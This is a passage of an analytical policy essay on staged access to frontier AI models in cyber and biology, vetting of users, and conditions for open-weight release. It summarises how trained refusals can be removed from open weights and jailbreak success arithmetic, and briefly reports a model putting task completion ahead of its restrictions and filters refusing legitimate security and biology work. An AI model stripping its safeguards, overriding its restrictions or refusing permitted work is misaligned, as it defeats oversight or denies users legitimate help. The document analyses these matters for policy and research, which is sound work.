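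A condition that outsiders could check might require that independent experts fail to break the safeguards in 500 hours, and that the filters block fewer than 1 in 100 legitimate security requests. It could also require the first users to have patched 80% of the critical flaws they found. The right figures are debatable, but a developer that publishes them beforehand can't quietly relax them when a competitor releases a similar model.

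Good behaviour by the first users is limited evidence that wider access would be safe. Suppose 200 organisations use a model for three months and the monitors find no misuse. By the 3/n approximation from the testing of models, this excludes a misuse rate above about 1.5% among organisations like these. At that rate, 150 of 10,000 new users would misuse the model. The new users will also differ from the first ones, whom the developer picked partly because they were trustworthy. The first stage can show whether the safeguards interfere with real work, but the developer has to pay experts to attack the safeguards to learn whether they stop attackers.

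### Three releases in 2026

#### Mythos Preview

Mythos became known in March, when Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public. In the draft, quoted in Fortune (2026), the company warned of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the restricted release the company announced on 7 April. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, and intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

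A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was extending its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations it counted for Mythos Preview. However, OpenAI was offering a less dangerous model, a variant of GPT-5.4, which scored well below Mythos Preview on AISI's expert cyber tasks.

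On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It wrote that general access would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic said no existing safeguards were sufficient.

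Anthropic probably settled for blunter safeguards. Fable 5 blocked cyber work that could serve either attack or defence, which is easier than telling the two apart. This may have been reasonable, but Anthropic had published no measurable condition in April, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had passed a test or the company had changed its mind about what it needed.

#### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

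The clearest paired release was that of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The two are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, but requests for exploits and penetration testing go to Anthropic's weaker Opus models. Mythos 5.1 went to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, at first only in US organisations.

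This arrangement gives most people nearly all of a new model's capabilities immediately, though they lose some performance even in ordinary work. On one coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, probably because a weaker model took over some of Fable's tasks.

The greater risk is that anyone can now try to get around the filters that block the dangerous capability. Anthropic had outside organisations attack the cyber safeguards before release, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way past them that would allow very serious misuse. This result is useful, but it covers only the attacks that people tried.

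The pair also shows why restrictions should depend on a model's ability, not its name. On a cyber test in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% without safeguards, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for everyday coding. A rule that restricted only models called Mythos would have missed Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's October programme does cover.

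#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra before releasing a restricted version. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, its highest level. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this warning and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment during training.

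OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said a small group of "alpha testers" would get the advanced cyber abilities first. Fortune reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak came first, and that paying users and developers were to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could review code for security but would not create exploits.

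The public version relies on several layers of safeguards because none is strong enough alone. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 20 would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915^20). If filters also caught 95% of what the trained refusals let through, that chance would fall to about 8%, and by then the monitors may have flagged the account.

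OpenAI also promised that Astra's advanced abilities would reach defenders through Daybreak Blue, but this has happened only in part. Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself, which individuals can't apply for. OpenAI may have good security reasons for this, but researchers who work alone are still waiting for the promised access.

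### Managed access in biology

Biologists use the term managed access for much the same idea. A provider keeps a sensitive tool on its own servers, checks who wants to use it and for what, and records what they do.

For general models, Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Fable 5.2, the current public model, sends many biology questions to a weaker model, while approved researchers can use Mythos 5.2 with safeguards adapted to professional research. Anthropic says the public filters now interrupt harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85% less often than when Fable 5 came out. But they still redirect research and development work, so a scientist who wants to use the strongest model to develop a new medicine has to apply.

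Specialised design tools are harder to manage. They are trained on biological sequences or structures and propose new proteins or genetic sequences. A chatbot can refuse a user who says they want to make a toxin, but a design tool may receive only a string of letters and a target to bind to, which could look the same whether the user is working on a drug or a poison. The provider therefore has to rely more on checking who the user is, comparing designs with lists of known hazards (which might miss new ones), and limiting the riskiest functions, such as redesigning parts of human viruses.

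Many good biological design tools are open-source. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it gave the model free protein-design software and had outside laboratories check the results. Nearly half of the designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. Binding to a target is useful in medicine and isn't dangerous in itself, but the test shows how much a general model can get out of freely available tools. Restricting access to the model would remove its skill in using these tools, but anyone could still download them.

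Managed access can therefore be only one part of a biosecurity policy. On 18 August, RAND (2026) published a strategy with nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through managed access and safeguards for open-source models. Another expands screening of materials that people could use to make a weapon and of the customers who order them. Two detect misuse by monitoring model use and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The remaining three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing of the source and a fast response to outbreaks.

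RAND expects that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone person with little training. A state programme can probably find another route, so a greater chance of getting caught matters more against states. RAND also warns that several of these measures, particularly access controls, lose their effect if the United States acts alone. A researcher whom an American company rejects may be able to use a similar tool from another country.

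### Who gets left out

Vetting unintentionally excludes some people. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from leading models, so those without approval are at a disadvantage.

Anthropic's lowest level accepts individual researchers, volunteers who maintain free software and bug bounty hunters. The next level, Red Team Access, is closed to anyone who works alone, however skilled they are. A university can apply as an organisation, but a professor who studies new methods of attack doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of applicant that Anthropic describes, which are in-house red teams, established testing firms, smaller testing firms and government teams.

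Researchers outside rich countries face further obstacles. Security certificates and audits can cost a lot relative to local pay. Mythos 5.1 went to American organisations first, after the government had suspended its predecessor over the summer. Anthropic also reviews every application for Specialized Access with US officials. An electricity company in Kenya may run the same equipment as one in Texas, but it has less reason to expect approval from Washington, and it might not want American officials to examine its security. Price is now a smaller barrier than approval, having fallen from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview, after the free credits, to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

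Strict vetting rejects many legitimate users for every attacker it stops, because few applicants are malicious. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are malicious. If vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 20% of the legitimate ones, it keeps out 45 attackers and 1,990 legitimate users, or about 44 legitimate users for every attacker. That might be worth it for a model that could help start an epidemic, but it is harder to defend for one that mostly speeds up ordinary security work.

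Some of this is avoidable. Universities and national cyber-response teams could vouch for people they know, which would help skilled applicants without certificates. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also decides the second application. Regulators could let rejected applicants appeal to an outside body, and require developers to publish approval rates by country and type of applicant.

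### Tiers of users matched to tiers of capability

At present companies write most of these rules themselves. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use which kind of system. They define three tiers:

- AI for Learning covers systems of limited ability for students and the public, with anonymous use and open weights.
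- AI for Exploration covers more capable systems for researchers and businesses, with identity checks that tighten as ability rises.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the strongest systems, which only vetted organisations may use, with full records and the possibility of withdrawal.

The public body rates each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier. A tutoring program that scores 2 on capability and 1 on everything else therefore belongs in the second tier, despite its educational purpose.

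This has advantages over company programmes. The field rating could catch a small biological design model that would be missed by tests based on training compute. An independent body could also publish its criteria and the evidence it wants, so that a company could no longer remove a user solely at its own discretion.

But taking the highest rating makes the scheme too blunt. Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in the top tier, so a weak model that answers a shop's email unsupervised would be available only to vetted organisations. The paired releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would also both be in the top tier because they have the same underlying capability, and the public would lose a model whose safeguards mainly restrict cyber and biology. A better scheme would rate each model together with its safeguards, separately for each field.

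Toh and Jain also express the permitted breadth of access as a formula:

B = max{X : R ≤ R_max}

X runs from 0, for no access, to 1, for anonymous downloading. R is the expected risk, which rises as access widens and the developer loses control, and R_max is the most risk the regulator will tolerate. Under the formula, the regulator allows the widest access that keeps R within R_max. But the formula includes no method for estimating R, so the regulator would still have to rely on uncertain guesses about attackers and harm, as with any tier based on expected harm. Nobody has tested the proposal in practice. Toh and Jain accept that it would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers elsewhere would publish their weights anyway.

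### Whether early access helps defenders more than attackers

The case for staged access in cyber is that defenders who get a strong model several months before attackers do can repair many existing software flaws first. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning when Mythos Preview came out, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

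There is good evidence that defenders find many software flaws when given access. By June the first 50 or so partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had already used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had patched both by the time Anthropic announced the programme in April. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, and reported in August that Google had fixed one.

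There is less evidence about repairs. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now confirming, disclosing and patching flaws. OpenAI found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and in August it was still working with others to fix them. TestingCatalog relays a more encouraging claim from OpenAI, that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security scanner as fixed. But it isn't clear how many of those were serious, or whether restricted access contributed to the fixes.

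The head start may also be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By August, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed AISI's simulated network, which Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. If partners found 10,000 flaws and maintainers fixed 1,000 a month, 6,000 would remain unfixed after four months.

How much it helps to fix only some flaws depends on how many flaws an attack needs. Suppose an attacker has planned five attacks that have no flaws in common, and defenders have fixed some share of all flaws, chosen at random. The table gives the chance that at least one attack still works.

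| Share of flaws fixed | Each attack needs one flaw | Each attack needs three flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99% | 70% |
| 80% | 67% | 4% |
| 95% | 23% | Under 0.1% |

A head start for defenders helps far more with well-built software, such as browsers and operating systems, because attackers usually have to combine several flaws and fixing any one of them breaks the attack. Mythos Preview, for example, had to chain flaws together to take over a Linux machine. An old system that can be taken over through a single flaw gains little until its owners have fixed nearly all of its flaws. Owners also have to install the patches. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, so a patch can briefly increase the danger for anyone slow to update.

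#### Leaks and stolen accounts

Early access helps defenders only while attackers don't have it too. The leaked draft post that revealed Mythos exposed information rather than the model itself, but it shows that a company guarding a dangerous system can make simple mistakes. *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, links to a report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. A headline on an aggregator is weak evidence, but the risk is plausible because every approved user has an account that somebody could steal.

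The risk of account theft grows with the number of users. If 200 organisations have 25 approved users each, there are 5,000 accounts, and a theft rate of 1 in 1,000 a year would mean five stolen accounts annually. Login security that cut the risk by 90% would reduce this to one every two years. OpenAI has required physical security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys, even at its lowest level, from 15 December. A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close the account.

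#### Unequal protection

The first users get better protection than everyone else, and sometimes a commercial advantage. Shares in several security companies fell by 5–11% after news of Mythos leaked, because investors feared that AI would replace their products. Two of those companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners and could work with the model while most of their competitors could not. Both protect many customers, which is a good reason to include them, but a developer that selects partners also gives those companies a business opportunity.

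When a partner fixes shared software, everyone who uses it benefits, but flaws in a town's custom-built billing system won't be found unless somebody scans it. Confidentiality widened this gap at first, as partners worried that attackers would target them if their findings got out. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share information with other companies, regulators, software maintainers and the public, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Anthropic has since added a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Scanning services that deliver patches without giving access to the model could reach many more organisations, though someone still has to apply the patches.

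Early access in cyber probably favours defenders, at least for major software whose makers can patch quickly. Releasing a model like Mythos Preview to everyone at once would have given attackers the same 10,000 flaws on the first day. But Anthropic and OpenAI report flaws found and fixed, not attacks prevented, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A regulator could estimate it better by requiring developers to report how many serious flaws their partners had confirmed, how many of those had patches, and how many affected users had installed them.

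Biological defenses can't be deployed as quickly as a software update. A model may help scientists design a vaccine, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and an attacker could act in the meantime. The better reason to give vetted biologists a strong model is the research it could support, including work on new medicines. A developer should weigh the danger against that benefit without counting on defenders getting a head start.

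## Open-weight models, whose release cannot be undone

Staged access works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Once the developer publishes them, neither it nor a government can control the copies.

### Why published weights need their own test

Suppose a developer learns two months after release that it placed a model in too low a tier. If the developer hosts the model, it can add filters or withdraw the model that day, so attackers have had two months of use. If it published the weights, attackers can keep using the model until a better one replaces it or defences catch up. If that takes three years from release, they have 18 times as long to use it.

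A regulator should therefore want more evidence before an open release. In the earlier example, placing a dangerous model in too low a tier was 20 times as bad as the opposite mistake, and 14 failed attacks in a row were enough to justify the lower tier. If open release makes that mistake three times worse, the regulator would need 19. Five more runs on AISI's simulated network would cost about $425, so the extra testing is cheap in cyber. It is harder to make sure that testers examine the same model that attackers will have.

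Hosted filters aren't part of the weights, so someone who downloads a model gets it without them. Trained refusals come with the weights, but that person can remove them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a single pattern in the internal calculations that largely controlled whether the model refused. When this pattern was suppressed, the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their other ability.

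Further training can have the same effect cheaply. By the earlier formula, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which costs about $6 at the chip prices assumed earlier.

OpenAI allowed for this when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as it could make it in biology and hacking. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its High level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. Measuring a model after this kind of training is a much better test for an open release than counting how often the published version refuses.

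A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of such text, though they could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Computation for that much retraining would cost about $17 at the same prices, or $175 for a model ten times the size. The attacker's main difficulty would be finding 300 million tokens of suitable text, so this safeguard is probably stronger against novices than against a state laboratory.

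It is less clear that omission works for cyber, because much of the skill that attacking software takes is ordinary programming skill. Alibaba and Tencent are trying something similar, however. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that both have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber ability. To judge such a model, testers need to try to restore the ability with as much money and data as a plausible attacker would have.

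### What open weights are good for

The case for publishing weights is strongest in research. A scientist who runs an experiment on a hosted model may not be able to repeat it a year later, because the developer has updated or retired the model. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment on the same model if it has a saved copy of the weights and a record of the settings.

Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal pattern by sending questions to a hosted chatbot. Open weights also help outside safety testers. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* describes an independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company. Fangcun found large safety improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead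 of the restrictions on it. Its chief executive says that open-weight models are easier for outsiders to scrutinize than closed ones. Fangcun has an interest in demand for such assessments, but its chief executive is plainly right about access. An open-weight model gives every tester much of the access that Charnock and colleagues reserve for their highest level, though not the developer's own documents and data.

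Privacy is a more practical benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can use it on patient records without sending them to another company. The hospital can also keep using the model if the developer raises prices, changes the terms or goes out of business.

Open weights can be cheaper as well. Suppose a university wants to classify 2 billion tokens of old court records. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP per million tokens, or roughly $0.19 of chip time at the prices assumed earlier, for a total of about $390. The same job would cost $16,000 with Mythos 5.2, which is priced at $8 per million input tokens. A university would seldom keep rented chips fully busy, but even if they sat idle nine-tenths of the time, the open-weight model would cost about $3,900. Mythos is a far stronger model, but the open-weight model may be good enough for sorting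 documents.

#### Small analog models

A developer that won't publish its strongest model could publish a small analog, meaning a much smaller model built with the same design, training methods and kind of data. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $25,000 at the same prices. That is trivial for a company that spends $100 million on the full model.

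Analogs suit research on how training shapes a model. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters to learn a good deal about filtering training data. Researchers could also use analogs of different sizes to check whether a result holds as models grow.

Analogs are a poor substitute for studying an ability that only the large model has. Nobody can learn how a model plans a 32-step attack from an analog that fails at step two. Nobody can use an analog to check whether the developer described the large model honestly, either, and the hospital gets a much weaker tool. A developer that withholds a dangerous model should still publish analogs, because they preserve some of the research at little risk, but they don't replace vetted researchers' access to the model itself.

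### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, has built its reputation on open weights. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that in December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies made general promises to test for severe threats, disclose what their models could do and set up internal safety structures. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of a policy that sets conditions for releasing weights. According to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (每日经济新闻, 2026), DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for assessing and managing its models' risks.

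The document was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the news site Guancha (观察者网) based on a user's saved copy. It is therefore uncertain whether DeepSeek is applying the policy, is revising it or has dropped it.

The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones
- chemical and biological weapons, including whether a model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread them
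- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception of large groups or of people who make important decisions
- loss of control, in which a system departs from its goals and escapes human direction

DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier in each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that a model's overall benchmark rank does not determine its tier. This is sensible because a model that is mediocre overall can be very good at biology.

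| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
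| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

The conditions for L2 come partly from IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, and those on committee approval from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

DeepSeek assesses a model separately for each way of releasing it. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not cover publishing the weights. A model could therefore stay on DeepSeek's servers indefinitely. Exame also notes that DeepSeek has not named any model it intends to keep closed.

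Every candidate for open release must go through tests in all four areas without the safeguards that DeepSeek puts around its hosted service. Testing this way accounts for the missing filters but not for people who train away refusals or restore a missing skill, so the tests should also include further training, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists evaluations of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the measures against misuse work. DeepSeek tests tendencies as well as ability because a model able to deceive people differs from one that is also inclined to, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less so for an open-weight one, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the model's inclinations by training it further.

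#### The safety margin

Red-line analysis is a check on whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of a risk-management framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 describes five kinds of red line across the four areas, each referring to where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what the model would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

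An L3 model needs a "sufficient" margin below the red line, and how strict that requirement is depends on how DeepSeek measures the margin. Suppose the red line is completing a simulated attack in 25% of runs, and a model with no safeguards succeeds in 1 of 20. Its score is 5%, which is 20 percentage points below the red line. But a true success rate of about 22%, only 3 points below the line, would also be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. A policy that compared the red line with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be much stricter than one that compared it with the score.

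DeepSeek admits that the limits are uncertain. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that they rest on expert judgement that keeps changing and is not unanimous. DeepSeek calls the rules a precaution until international regulation settles, and expects to revise them.

The company also judges its own models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. The committee gives security staff a formal say, but its members work for a company that gains users by publishing strong models. And because the company records the safety margin internally, outsiders can't check whether it counted 3 points or 20 as sufficient.

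Chinese companies' record on publishing safety tests gives some reason for concern. The Actualno article cites an October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, in which only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine leading Chinese AI companies had published safety results. Many of the others were probably minor variants that needed little testing, so the figure overstates the problem. But with so few published results, outsiders have little to compare with DeepSeek's promises.

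#### A benchmark that moves with competitors

Both of DeepSeek's thresholds are relative to other companies' models, so they rise whenever a competitor releases a better model. In this invented example, two DeepSeek models are awaiting release, and the scores measure cyber ability without safeguards.

| | In January | In May |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 50 | 65 |
| Best hosted model | 70 | 85 |
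| Model A, which scores 60 | L2 | L1 |
| Model B, which scores 75 | L3 | L2 |

By May, DeepSeek could publish Model A after an ordinary assessment, and Model B would no longer need the margin required at L3, even though neither model has changed. A threshold based on added risk has the same weakness when its baseline includes rival models.

A good argument for the lower tier is that if anyone can already download a model that scores 65, one that scores 60 gives attackers little they don't have. If DeepSeek held it back, that would do little for public safety, and users would lose a model that might be cheaper or better in their language. For a similar reason, the EU's Code of Practice excuses developers from securing the weights of a model less capable than one people can already download.

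The argument is much weaker for L3. A leading hosted model sits behind filters, user checks and monitoring, so its existence doesn't give an attacker the same ability. When the best hosted score rises from 70 to 85, a published model that scores 75 is just as useful to an attacker as before. DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis at L2, but it would no longer be explicitly banned from publishing without a documented margin.

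The rule also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If one company publishes a model without testing it, and that model scores 80, every model that scores below 80 falls to L1. Another problem is that DeepSeek can test the leading hosted models only as far as its rivals allow. Anthropic would be unlikely to give it access to Mythos 5.2, so DeepSeek would have to rely on published scores, which may come from different tests.

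Adding a fixed threshold to the relative ones would solve most of this. DeepSeek could require the L3 margin for any model that completes a given simulated attack in, say, 25% of runs, whatever its competitors have released. If an equally dangerous open-weight model already existed, the committee could consider that in its analysis, and would have to give its reasons. The red lines may already set a fixed limit of this kind, but the policy does not require red-line analysis for L1 models.

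### Degrees of openness

Developers have more choices than hosting a model or publishing all of it. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from February 2026, proposes tiers of openness instead of a choice between open and closed. A developer's freedom to release a model would depend on a rigorous risk assessment and on demonstrated safety. The table lists some forms of release that such a scheme could use.

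| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Send requests | Nearly everything |
| Hosted model that users can train further | Also adapt it to their own data | Nearly everything, including the adapted versions |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Inspect the model and repeat experiments exactly | Future sharing, but not a leak |
| Weights of a small analog | Inspect, adapt and run the small model privately | Access to the large model only |
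| Full weights | All of this with the full model | Nothing |

Public access to a model near a biological threshold might stay at the second row, while vetted researchers could inspect the model on the developer's own computers. A model less capable than those people can already download could go straight to the last row.

Sharing weights with researchers is the least stable of these arrangements. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved applicants, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A regulator should therefore treat a model as fully open once its developer has sent the weights to more than a few well-secured institutions. Researchers can often inspect a dangerous model on machines that the developer or a public body controls. They lose some independence this way, but a single careless recipient can't release the model to everyone.

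Tiered openness can also weaken competition. The companies that host the strongest models earn money from keeping them closed, and could cite safety as a reason to publish less. Tying each step to a stated result would make that harder. Developers should have to show which threshold a model crossed if they withhold it as too dangerous, and that it crossed none if they publish it.

#### Scheduled releases and a safe harbour

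Another proposal would create a safe harbour for scheduled open releases, giving developers that plan and announce such a release some protection from legal penalties. This is attractive because open-weight developers cannot control what strangers do with a model, but a court or regulator might still blame them for it.

Under a safe harbour, the developer could name a release date 60 days ahead and give testers the exact weights it intends to publish. The testers would remove the model's refusals, try to restore any missing abilities and report by day 40. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer would publish on day 60 and be protected against claims that it should have tested more. If the model crosses it, the developer could still make its case to the regulator, but without that protection.

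The schedule would also give defenders advance warning. If testers found that a model could exploit a common kind of flaw, software makers would have about 20 days to prepare before anyone could download the model. Announcing the finding would help attackers very little, since they couldn't use the model any sooner.

The safe harbour should lapse if the developer withheld test results or changed the weights after the tests. It should also cover only the threats the testers examined, because passing a cyber test is no evidence about biological risks. A broader safe harbour would shift the losses from undetected dangers from the developer to the victims, while prompting little extra testing.

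### How European and American rules treat open models

At the lower level, the EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends at the upper level, where developers must evaluate and secure a model whether or not they publish its weights.

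This is a reasonable place to draw the line in principle, but training compute decides most cases. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A similar model under a suitable licence would get the exemption unless the AI Office designated it, even if it proved unusually good at hacking.

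European enforcement is also weaker after an open release. An order to withdraw or recall a hosted model would stop its use, but the same order for an open-weight model would remove only the official copy. The Act therefore protects against dangerous open-weight models mainly through evaluation before release, and the Commission should review those evaluations first.

#### The American dispute

In the United States, the dispute is over whether to exempt open-weight models from the federal testing framework that followed President Trump's voluntary order of June 2026.

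The best case for the exemption begins with competition with China. American officials can't make a Chinese developer wait for a test before it publishes weights, and anyone in America can download them. If an American company had to wait 30 days or more and a Chinese one did not, users would turn to the Chinese model, and the public would be no safer. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warns that wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries others rely on for technology, and may affect AI governance and safety. Supporters can add that many open-weight developers are small firms or universities, for whom a fixed testing cost is a heavy burden, and that anyone can test the model after release. Most open-weight models are also less capable than the best hosted models, so the government would be using scarce testers on models that add little danger.

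The case against exempting open-weight models from testing is that their release cannot be undone. A test can prevent harm only before the weights are released, so an exemption removes the test where it matters most. It also encourages companies to make the riskier choice, because they can avoid the delay by publishing the weights. Anyone can test the model after release, but if a test then shows that it should have stayed private, it is too late.

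The value of testing an American open-weight model depends largely on whether people can already download one that is equally capable. If a Chinese model of equal ability is available, a federal test of the American one would protect nobody. If the American model would be clearly stronger, the government has good reason to examine it before release, because it would give attackers something new. An exemption should therefore depend on ability. Officials could exempt any model that falls below the best existing open-weight model in each area of risk, which a quick screening test could usually establish, and fully test the rest. This approach is close to DeepSeek's L1 and would spare nearly all small developers and universities from full testing.

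Such a rule would still do nothing about foreign developers. But if the framework stays voluntary, the rule would add little burden for American developers, and the government would at least get some warning of what was about to become public.

### How much time withholding buys

If a government or company keeps a hosted model from the public, open-weight developers may still release a similarly capable one within months. Epoch AI put the lag between the best hosted and open-weight models at about four months, and Mozilla's estimate for Chinese open-weight models was about the same. AISI found two Chinese models to be 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, but thought it had probably underestimated their abilities slightly, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

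The more recent test of Kimi K3 gives a rough check. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had completed AISI's simulated network four months after AISI reported the first success, by Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 succeeded less often, so four months is probably how long an open-weight model took to do the task at all, and matching Mythos Preview's reliability may take longer.

If a developer withholds a model for W months, and open-weight models match it after L months, the time that attackers go without the ability is

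time bought = the smaller of W and L

If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 months, withholding a closed model for a year delays attackers' access to its capabilities by only 4 months. For the remaining 8 months, the restriction still inconveniences legitimate users, while attackers can download an equivalent model. A developer should therefore review its restrictions when a comparable open-weight model appears, as well as when its own safeguards improve.

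Testing uses up part of this time. If the government takes a month to test a model before any defender gets it, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves 3 to 6 months for repairs. In the earlier example, partners had found 10,000 flaws and maintainers fixed 1,000 a month. The table gives the chance that at least one of an attacker's five planned attacks still works when the open-weight model arrives.

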